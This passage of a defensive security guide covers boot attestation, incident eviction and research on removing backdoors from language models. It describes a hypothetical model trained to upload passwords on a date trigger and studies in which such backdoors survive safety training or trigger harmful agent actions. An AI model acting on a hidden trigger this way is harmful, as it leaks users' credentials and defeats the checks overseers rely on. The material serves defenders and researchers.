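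H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, so a malicious layer cannot prevent its own measurement.

A toy version of H shows how the chain works. Multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement, and keep the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the clean firmware, boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) and kernel have measurements of 42, 15 and 63. On the second machine, an attacker has altered the boot loader, so its measurement is 16:

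| Layer | Clean machine | Machine with an altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42, keep 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42, keep 42 |
| Boot loader | 7 × 42 + 15 = 309, keep 09 | 7 × 42 + 16 = 310, keep 10 |
| Kernel | 7 × 9 + 63 = 126, keep 26 | 7 × 10 + 63 = 133, keep 33 |

The final value is 33 instead of 26, although the firmware and the kernel are genuine. With this toy function, the altered boot loader could hide the change by reporting a false measurement of 56 for the kernel, since 7 × 10 + 56 is 126, which gives 26 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a false measurement when the function is SHA-256.

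A compromised machine could still display the right number on its screen, so a separate computer, the verifier, has to check it:

1. The verifier sends the machine a new random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine returns the signed values along with a log of every measurement.
4. The verifier checks the signature and makes sure that the key belongs to a genuine TPM in the right machine. The random number shows that the answer is not an old one.
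5. It repeats the calculation from the log. If someone has altered the log, the result will not match the signed value.
6. It compares each measurement in the log with a list of approved software.

The list has to be current, or every routine update will look like an attack. The verifier also needs a record of which TPM is in which machine, because a compromised machine could otherwise forward the verifier's request to a clean one and return that machine's response.

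Measured boot works only if the code that makes the first measurement is sound. It also records software only as it loads, so an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the genuine kernel will not change the measurements. Linux can also measure programs and other files as it opens them, but this would still miss malware like fast16, which altered programs in memory after reading correct copies from the disk.

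### Attesting GPUs

A TPM usually records little about what is running inside a GPU, so NVIDIA's data centre GPUs have had their own form of attestation since the H100. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings, then signs a report with a private key unique to that chip. The report includes a random number from the verifier. The verifier checks that NVIDIA certified the key and has not revoked it, then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

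A GPU report of this kind does not identify the model. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider cannot read it. In a typical setup, the processor attests the virtual machine and the GPU attests its own firmware. Software in the virtual machine can then measure the model file before loading it. The customer needs all three results and needs to know that they come from the same system.

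Physical access can defeat some of these protections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, and the patterns let the team recover secret keys, including those Intel's processors use for attestation. With these, the team could sign false statements that looked genuine. They also showed that an attacker could use this to make an AI job appear to run under NVIDIA's GPU protection when it did not.

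Another attack published that autumn, Battering RAM, used a device costing about $50 to defeat memory encryption on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD don't promise that their protections will stop physical attacks of this sort. The attacks matter more to a company that rents servers than to one that keeps its own in a locked room, because customers who rent often use attestation to avoid having to trust the provider's staff. After TEE.fail, these customers also need some assurance about who can open the server.

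### When a device checks itself

Remote attestation is useful because the software under suspicion controls neither the signing key nor the judgement. Ivanti's integrity checker was weaker because it ran on the device it was checking. Ivanti makes Connect Secure, a device that lets employees reach their company's network from outside. Intruders began exploiting flaws in it in December 2023. Customers could use the checker to look for new or changed files that might show a device was affected. One version was built into the device, and customers downloaded the other, called the external version, and ran it there.

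In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warned in *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* that both versions of the tool had failed in real incidents. Investigators found web shells, small programs that let an intruder run commands through a web server, on devices where the tool had reported no mismatched files. Some intruders had also overwritten files, changed their dates and returned the device to a clean state, so a later scan would have found nothing. In a laboratory, CISA's researchers kept full control of a virtual version of the device even after a factory reset.

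Ivanti disputed the laboratory finding. It said nobody had seen the technique used in a real attack, and that an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the device. It also said it knew of no intruder who had kept access after a customer installed the security updates and reset the device as instructed. The company had released an improved external checker two days before the warning, and CISA recommended running it.

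Ivanti may be right about the laboratory technique, but the checker missed web shells in real incidents. Ivanti itself describes the tool as a snapshot that focuses on known attacks and may not detect an intruder who has restored the device to a clean state. Because factory resets had not worked consistently, the company also stopped recommending them for virtual devices that customers had not yet reset successfully, and advised installing a new copy instead.

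Later malware attacked the checks directly. CISA (2025) describes RESURGE, which intruders installed on Connect Secure devices through a different flaw. It can manipulate integrity checks, survive restarts and alter the firmware that starts the device. According to Snow (2026), CISA has since found that RESURGE can stay dormant until an attacker tries to connect, so it may remain undetected on some devices.

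In 2024, CISA advised choosing products that an owner can restore from trusted media. The agency saw returning a device to its manufacturer as the only way to establish trust when the device's software can alter the tool that checks it. A clean result from such a tool may be correct, but a compromised device could give the same result.

### A back door with a perfect record

Suppose a publisher secretly trains a model to upload passwords whenever the date is in 2026, as SilentCall did, then signs it and releases it with complete provenance. A customer downloads it to a server with genuine firmware and an approved kernel, and the server and its GPUs pass remote attestation. Every hash and signature is correct, but on 1 January 2026 the model starts uploading passwords. The customer knows exactly what is running and where it came from, but still needs separate evidence that it is harmless,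 such as a code review, tests under varied conditions or a log of the commands it runs.

The records make that separate evidence more useful. If one laboratory finds the back door, every customer can compare hashes and learn within minutes which of their servers have the same model. If the laboratory finds nothing, the hashes show which copies that result applies to, and attestation can show whether a server loaded the examined model.

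## Removing hidden access and returning to service

Deleting malicious software does not necessarily get rid of the person who planted it. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, a free web application that helps defenders draw up a removal plan, distinguishes eradication, which means removing malware and whatever restarts it, from eviction, a coordinated effort to remove an intruder and keep them out. An intruder with one working key can undo a thorough clean-up, so the order of the work matters:

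1. Establish the earliest date on which the break-in could have happened.
2. Find every machine and credential that the intruder could have reached since then.
3. Cut all of the intruder's access at once.
4. Replace the credentials from a clean machine.
5. Rebuild the affected machines from trusted sources.
6. Restore only data that someone has checked.
7. Watch the restored system closely.

### How Trivy's attackers kept their access

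The team behind Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM, replaced its credentials after the first theft, but the attackers came back twice. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives these dates:

- **Late February 2026:** Attackers stole a privileged access token.
- **1 March:** The team disclosed the theft and replaced credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.
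- **19 March:** The attackers used their remaining access to publish malicious versions of Trivy. The team contained the attack about three hours later.
- **22 March:** The attackers published two more malicious versions on Docker's public registry. Later that day they made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public.

Microsoft (2026) also traces the attack of 19 March to an earlier incident that the team had not fully cleaned up.

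According to the OSV vulnerability database's advisory on the attack, the credential replacement on 1 March was not atomic, meaning that the team did not disable all the old credentials at the same moment. An attacker with an old token that still worked could have used it to steal the new credentials as the team issued them.

Suppose an attacker has stolen keys A and B, and key A can read the place where the team stores its keys. On Monday the team replaces B and stores the new copy, which the attacker reads with A. On Tuesday the team replaces A. Both original keys are now useless, but the attacker has the new B. If the team had disabled both old keys before creating any new ones, the attacker could not have read the replacements.

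The advisory presents this only as something the attackers could have done. Disabling every old credential at once would have prevented it. They may instead have used a credential that the team overlooked, which a complete list of credentials would have prevented.

### Dating the break-in and finding what it reached

A search of the records should usually start earlier than the day someone noticed the attack. An investigator who searched Trivy's records only from 19 March would have missed the theft, about three weeks earlier, that made the attack possible. With a malicious package, the search should start from the first time any machine downloaded it. That machine may have been a build machine, not the server where the problem later appeared. If the logs do not go back far enough, the safest starting point is the last date with good evidence that the machine was clean.

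This date also determines which backups are safe to use. If the defender sets it too late, they may restore a backup that already contains the malware, and if they set it too early, they will throw away good work.

The next step is to find everything the intruder could reach. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises looking for signs of the intruder on other potential targets as well as the machines known to be affected. A superficial search may let the intrusion continue indefinitely on an unmonitored machine.

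CISA faced this problem on a large scale after attackers put a back door into updates of SolarWinds' network management software in 2020. Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells agencies to first identify their trust boundaries by finding the systems that issue logins and then everything that accepts those logins. The same approach works for an AI server. The defender lists the credentials on the first machine and what each one gives access to, then does the same for every machine on that list until no new machines or credentials appear.

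A token on an inference server might let its holder start jobs on 40 other machines. If one of those machines has a key to the company's training data storage, the holder could reach the data even though the inference server had no direct access to it.

This list is shorter when systems are kept separate. Aqua Security's commercial products shared no repositories, build systems, credentials or signing systems with the open-source project, and the company found no sign that the attack had affected them.

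The list of credentials to replace should cover much more than passwords. Aqua Security told Trivy's users to replace credentials including database logins, private keys for website certificates, private network settings and container registry keys. An AI team would also need to replace its tokens for model-sharing sites, experiment trackers and paid model services, and any key it uses to sign models.

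### Deciding when to act

An intruder who notices the investigation may switch to another way in. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) therefore advise defenders not to upload malware samples to public analysis services, where the intruder might see them, and to warn users by phone instead of email. After the SolarWinds attack, CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the worst-affected organisations never to discuss their plans over compromised systems. Many AI teams would then have to avoid their usual chat service if an intruder could use a stolen token to read its messages.

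An intruder who still has access may steal more data or reach more machines while the defender investigates. NIST warns that leaving an intruder in place to gather evidence can be dangerous and recommends consulting the legal department first.

Whether to cut off access immediately or watch the intruder first depends on the attack. If an automatic program has just stolen every key on a server, the defender should isolate the server and disable its keys immediately, even before the list of access routes is complete. The keys may already be in use, and watching longer would reveal little. If a skilled person seems to have been moving around the network for months, it may be worth spending a day or two quietly finding every route before closing them all at once. Closing only the first route would alert the intruder and leave the others open.

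### Cutting access and issuing new credentials

The defender cuts access by isolating the affected machines and disabling every credential on the list in one planned operation. If that is impossible, the defender should first disable any credential that can read or create others, such as an administrator's login or a token for the store of keys. The defender also has to end open sessions, since changing a password does not always end them, and delete any accounts or login keys the intruder added.

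Removing hidden access will probably interrupt the service. Aqua Security eventually locked down every automated action, service account and token in its open-source organisation. A lockdown on 1 March would have caused disruption, but much less than the events that followed.

Administrators should create the new credentials on a machine that the intruder could never reach, because an intruder may be able to copy a key created on a compromised laptop. For the same reason, they should install the new keys only on machines that they have rebuilt or have good reason to think are clean.

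Some passwords need to be changed twice. CISA's *Reset Credentials for Local Administrator Accounts Twice* (2025) explains that some operating systems keep hashes of both the current and the previous password, and an intruder may be able to log in with a stolen hash. The second change removes the old hash. CISA's *Reset Service Account Passwords* (2025) covers accounts that programs use, which are easy to forget because nobody logs in to them by hand.

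Finally, someone should try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. LiteLLM's team marked a leaked key for revocation in May 2026 but never revoked it, a mistake that a one-minute test would have caught, and an attacker used the key in October.

### Cleaning, rebuilding or replacing the machine

Once the intruder has no working credentials, the defender can deal with the machines:

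| Approach | What it removes | What can survive | When US agencies advise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning in place | The files, accounts and startup entries that the examiner found | Anything the examiner missed; back doors in firmware | CISA includes replacing compromised files in its advice on malware, but alongside restoring the whole machine |
| Wiping the disk and rebuilding | Everything on the disk, including malware that nobody found | Back doors in firmware; malware in the installation files or restored data | CISA recommends it generally for machines with malware |
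| Replacing the hardware | Back doors in firmware as well | Malware in the installation files or restored data | CISA mentions it for infections that are hard to remove, such as rootkits; NIST for highly sophisticated intruders whose methods are not fully known |

None of these approaches makes a stolen credential useless.

Cleaning a system in place is the weakest option because it works only if the examiner has found everything. It may be acceptable for an unauthorised copy of an ordinary support tool if complete logs, stored on another machine, show that nobody ever connected to it. If an intruder could have run programs of their choice, rebuilding the system is usually quicker than proving that nothing else is hidden on it.

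A rebuild can also bring the malware back. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host* (2025) advises checking that the installation files are clean, wiping the disk securely, reinstalling everything and then applying security updates. On an AI server, the installation files include container images, drivers and Python packages, so the defender needs known-safe versions of each. The defender also has to fix whatever let the intruder in before reconnecting the machine, or an automatic update could install the same malicious package again.

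CISA's *Remove Known Malware* (2025) recommends rebuilding or replacing hardware when an infection is hard to remove. A rootkit, which is malware that hides itself from the operating system's users, does not always justify buying a new server. If it is stored on the disk, wiping the disk removes it. Replacement makes more sense when someone may have altered the firmware and nobody can check it. Technicians may also be able to use separate equipment to rewrite the firmware chips with the manufacturer's files. This is worth trying on a server full of expensive GPUs if the equipment can reach every chip that stores firmware.

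### Firestarter, a back door that survived updates

Installing a security update closes the hole that an intruder used, but it may not remove a back door the intruder has already installed. Attackers installed Firestarter, a back door in Cisco firewalls, before 25 September 2025, while the holes they used were still open. It remained after owners installed the fixed software that Cisco released that month. Cisco (2026) explains that the attackers kept their access through FXOS, the operating system underneath the firewall software.

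CISA and its British counterpart confirmed that intruders kept their access even after updates and restarts, according to National Law Review's *CISA Warning* (2026). At least one US federal agency had an infected device. In April 2026, about seven months after the fixes, CISA gave federal agencies a day or so to check their devices and until 30 April to hard-reset them, SecurityWeek (2026) reports.

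An AI team might use such a firewall to isolate a suspect server and record its traffic. If the firewall has a back door, the intruder could alter those records or let the server's traffic through. The defender should therefore include the firewall among the machines the intruder could reach, and check it before relying on it.

### Deciding which AI files and results to keep

A rebuilt server still needs its models and data, some of which may have taken months to produce. CISA urges extreme caution when copying data from an affected machine because the copy may also be compromised. NIST likewise advises checking backups before using them. For each AI file, it helps to ask when it was made, whether an independent record can confirm its contents, and how much it would cost to make again.

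A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. One saved before the break-in is safe to keep if its hash matches a record the intruder could not reach. Any checkpoint saved after the break-in is suspect, even if the intruder altered only one training step, because each step builds on the last. Large training jobs also combine results from many machines, so one compromised machine could affect all the weights.

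Suppose a training job saves a checkpoint every six hours. At 09:00 on Thursday, the team discovers a break-in that could have happened as early as 09:00 on Monday. The last safe checkpoint is from 06:00 on Monday. Scanning the later checkpoints could not show that they were clean, so the team loses 75 hours of training. Repeating that work on 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $150,000.

The team can compare each dataset file's hash with an earlier one or download the file again from its source. Data collected during the intrusion needs closer review because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a back door. The team should discard any training examples that a compromised model wrote. Research published this year has shown that a new model can learn to steal data when it is trained on examples from a tampered-with system.

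**Compiled models and other derived files** are easier to recreate than to check. The team should recompile the model from verified weights with a clean compiler, and recreate search indexes, stored answers and processed copies of datasets. A model fine-tuned from suspect weights is also suspect.

Benchmark scores, predictions and simulation results produced while an intruder had access may be false. The team can check them by rerunning a random sample on a clean machine. If 300 rerun results all match the originals, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rest are wrong. But a random sample could miss the changes if the intruder altered only a few important results, as fast16 did with simulations of high explosives, so the team should also rerun every result that led to an important decision, such as releasing a model.

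### Whether training can remove a back door from weights

Sometimes no clean copy of a model exists, for instance because the publisher planted the back door. The defender can then look for another model or try to remove the back door by further training.

An early study, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), tested whether ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training could remove back doors. In adversarial training, trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Some back doors survived all three methods, according to Huang, Puri and colleagues in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which would make a back door harder to find. The final report of the TrojAI programme also treats complete removal as an unsolved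 problem.

Several groups have since made progress by planting a second back door on purpose and then training it out, in the hope that the unknown one will disappear too. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion weights, which they set up as an agent:

1. They planted a back door, A, to play the part of the attacker's. A trigger such as the name of a city made the agent do something harmful, such as delete a file or transfer money.
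2. They planted a second back door, B, with a different trigger and a different harmful action.
3. They trained the model to behave normally when B's trigger appeared, and measured whether A still worked.

Planting B alone erased A in about 56% of 115 experiments. A survived intact in about 15% and partly in about 10%. In the other 19% or so, A's trigger set off B's harmful action. A defender who stopped after the second step could therefore have left the attacker with a working trigger and a new way to do damage.

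The third step removed most of the back doors that had survived. A's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the team trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action. The first kind of training looks better, but there were too few runs to be sure. It reduced the model's success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

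Planting another back door worked less well on models that originally had two to four, erasing only 28 of 78 (about 36%). When the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that back door out, 52 of the other 60 measurements also fell below 5%. Defenders will seldom know a trigger, but in a smaller test without that knowledge, 19 of 21 measurements fell below 5%.

Huang and colleagues had trained the model to write a particular phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, which is unusual for a back door, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. These shared phrases probably help to explain why A's trigger sometimes set off B's action, and why A never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type. A real attacker would have no reason to train a model to write such phrases, so the method might work less well on a real back door.

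The team also examined the model's intermediate calculations after the third step. In the example they show, the model answered A's trigger normally, but traces of the trigger were still visible in the middle layers. It is unclear whether later training could bring the harmful behaviour back.

### Why removing one back door can remove another

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, offer an explanation. They studied back doors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. For each trigger t, they measured the average change that it caused in the model's activations:

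TAC(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the list of activations in one layer for a prompt x. The team then compared the changes caused by two different triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a strange word and a writing style. Different triggers therefore seem to switch off the model's refusals in much the same way, so training that blocks one may block the others.

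Their method uses 200 examples to plant the dummy back door and another 200 to remove it. They tested it on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and on some larger ones. They report that it greatly reduced the unknown back door's success rate, with little loss of usefulness, and did better than existing defences. Each success rate came from 99 harmful requests, so even if the back door failed on all of them, its true success rate could be as high as about 3%.

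An important limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the back door to do. Planting and removing a dummy back door for harmful requests might not remove one that uploads passwords. Huang and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their second back door usually had a different purpose from the first, but the results come from a single model.

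### Removing the neurons behind a back door

A third method disables parts of the model. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for words that make the model process a harmful request as though it were harmless. They then identify the neurons (individual computing units) that matter most to this change and disable them. Across six open models, disabling only 0.1% of the neurons cut the success rate of back doors by more than 95%. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

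The 95% reduction is relative, so a back door that worked 60% of the time could still work up to 3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could keep trying would need about 33 attempts on average to succeed once. The method also starts from harmful requests, so it might not find a back door that activates during ordinary work.

The team based its approach partly on the finding that a trigger works about equally well anywhere in the prompt, but its own figures only partly support this. In one kind of attack on a Llama 2 model, the trigger worked 66% of the time at the start of the prompt and 18% at the end.

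A more basic problem with all three methods is that a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the treatment worked. The researchers could test this because they had planted the back doors themselves. An attacker can also prepare for the treatment, and Huang and colleagues cite recent work on back doors designed to survive several rounds of further training.

If a verified clean copy of the model exists, the defender should use it. If there is no alternative, treating the suspect model is reasonable, but the treated model should have access only to tools and data that the defender could accept losing control of.

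### Returning to service and watching for the intruder

NIST advises checking restored systems for signs of compromise and fixing the causes of the break-in before putting the systems back into use. It also recommends deciding in advance what conditions will mark the end of the recovery. Otherwise, the team may declare the incident over because people are tired or customers are complaining.

The team should bring the service back in stages. The rebuilt server can start with a strict list of permitted destinations and a small share of the requests, while someone compares its behaviour with an unaffected machine's. The team should also keep blocking the attackers' known addresses and set an alarm for any attempt to contact them.

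Old credentials can help detect intruders at this stage. If someone tries to log in with a disabled key, the attempt will fail, but it will show that a thief still has the key and where the attempt came from. CISA also suggests planting fake accounts and data that legitimate users would have no reason to use.

A week without suspicious activity proves very little about whether hidden access is gone. Trivy's attackers came back less than three days after the team had contained the attack of 19 March. But some credentials from the March LiteLLM attack still worked almost five months later, and Firestarter stayed on devices for about seven months after the fixes. The closest monitoring might last a few weeks, but alarms on old keys and addresses need few resources and can stay in place for a year or more.

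### Example: two hours with a malicious package

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own GPU server. At 09:50 its build pipeline installs a malicious package while making a new container image. The server starts using the image at 10:00, and the team sees a public warning about the package at 12:00. The package steals credentials and installs a service that can download and run other programs. The router's log shows an upload to the attackers at 10:01 and regular contact afterwards, but the traffic is encrypted, so nobody knows what the service downloaded.

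The server ran the package for two hours, but the earliest possible date of compromise is 09:50, when the pipeline installed it. At 12:00 the team isolates the server and the pipeline at the network switch and disables every credential that either could read. It then copies the server's memory and disk as evidence. The team decides what to do with each asset as follows:

| Asset | Decision | Reason |
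|---|---|---|
| Build pipeline | Rebuild it, and withdraw anything it has published since 09:50 | It ran the package before the server did |
| Container image | Discard it and build a new one with known-safe package versions | It would infect every server that used it |
| Server's disk | Wipe it and reinstall everything | The attackers could have run any program |
| Server's hardware | Keep it if the firmware matches the manufacturer's files; otherwise rewrite or replace the firmware chips | Two hours is long enough to alter firmware, but nothing suggests that anyone did |
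| Other machines in the cluster | Search them all, and rebuild any with an unexplained job or missing logs | The server had a token that could start jobs on them |
| Passwords, tokens and login keys | Disable them all at 12:00 and issue new ones from a clean laptop | The theft took about a minute |
| Website certificate | Revoke it and create a new private key | A thief with the old key could impersonate the chatbot |
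| Original model weights | Download them again and check the hash | This is easier than examining the server's copy |
| Company's fine-tuned weights | Restore them from storage if they match a hash recorded elsewhere last week | The server's token could also write to that storage |
| Compiled model | Discard it and compile the verified weights again | Checking it would be harder than remaking it |
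| Search index of company documents | Restore the previous day's copy and add the new documents again | The server could have changed the index |
| Stored answers | Delete them | The chatbot could repeat a false answer to other users |
| Users' conversations | Keep them as evidence, but do not train on them | The attackers could have read or altered them, and the company may have to tell the users |
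| 4,800 answers sent between 10:00 and 12:00 | Rerun them on the rebuilt server, and contact users where an important answer differs | The attackers could have changed what the model told people |
| A benchmark score from 11:00 | Discard it and run the benchmark again | The server could have reported a false score |

Some of the 4,800 answers will differ only in wording, so the team should look for changes in substance, such as a different dose, price or web address.

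The fine-tuned weights are the hardest to replace. If the company had not recorded their hash anywhere else, it could look for a copy on a backup system that the stolen token could not reach. If there were no such copy, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning from the original weights and checked data. That might take a few days, but it would be safer than trusting a file that the attackers had two hours to change.
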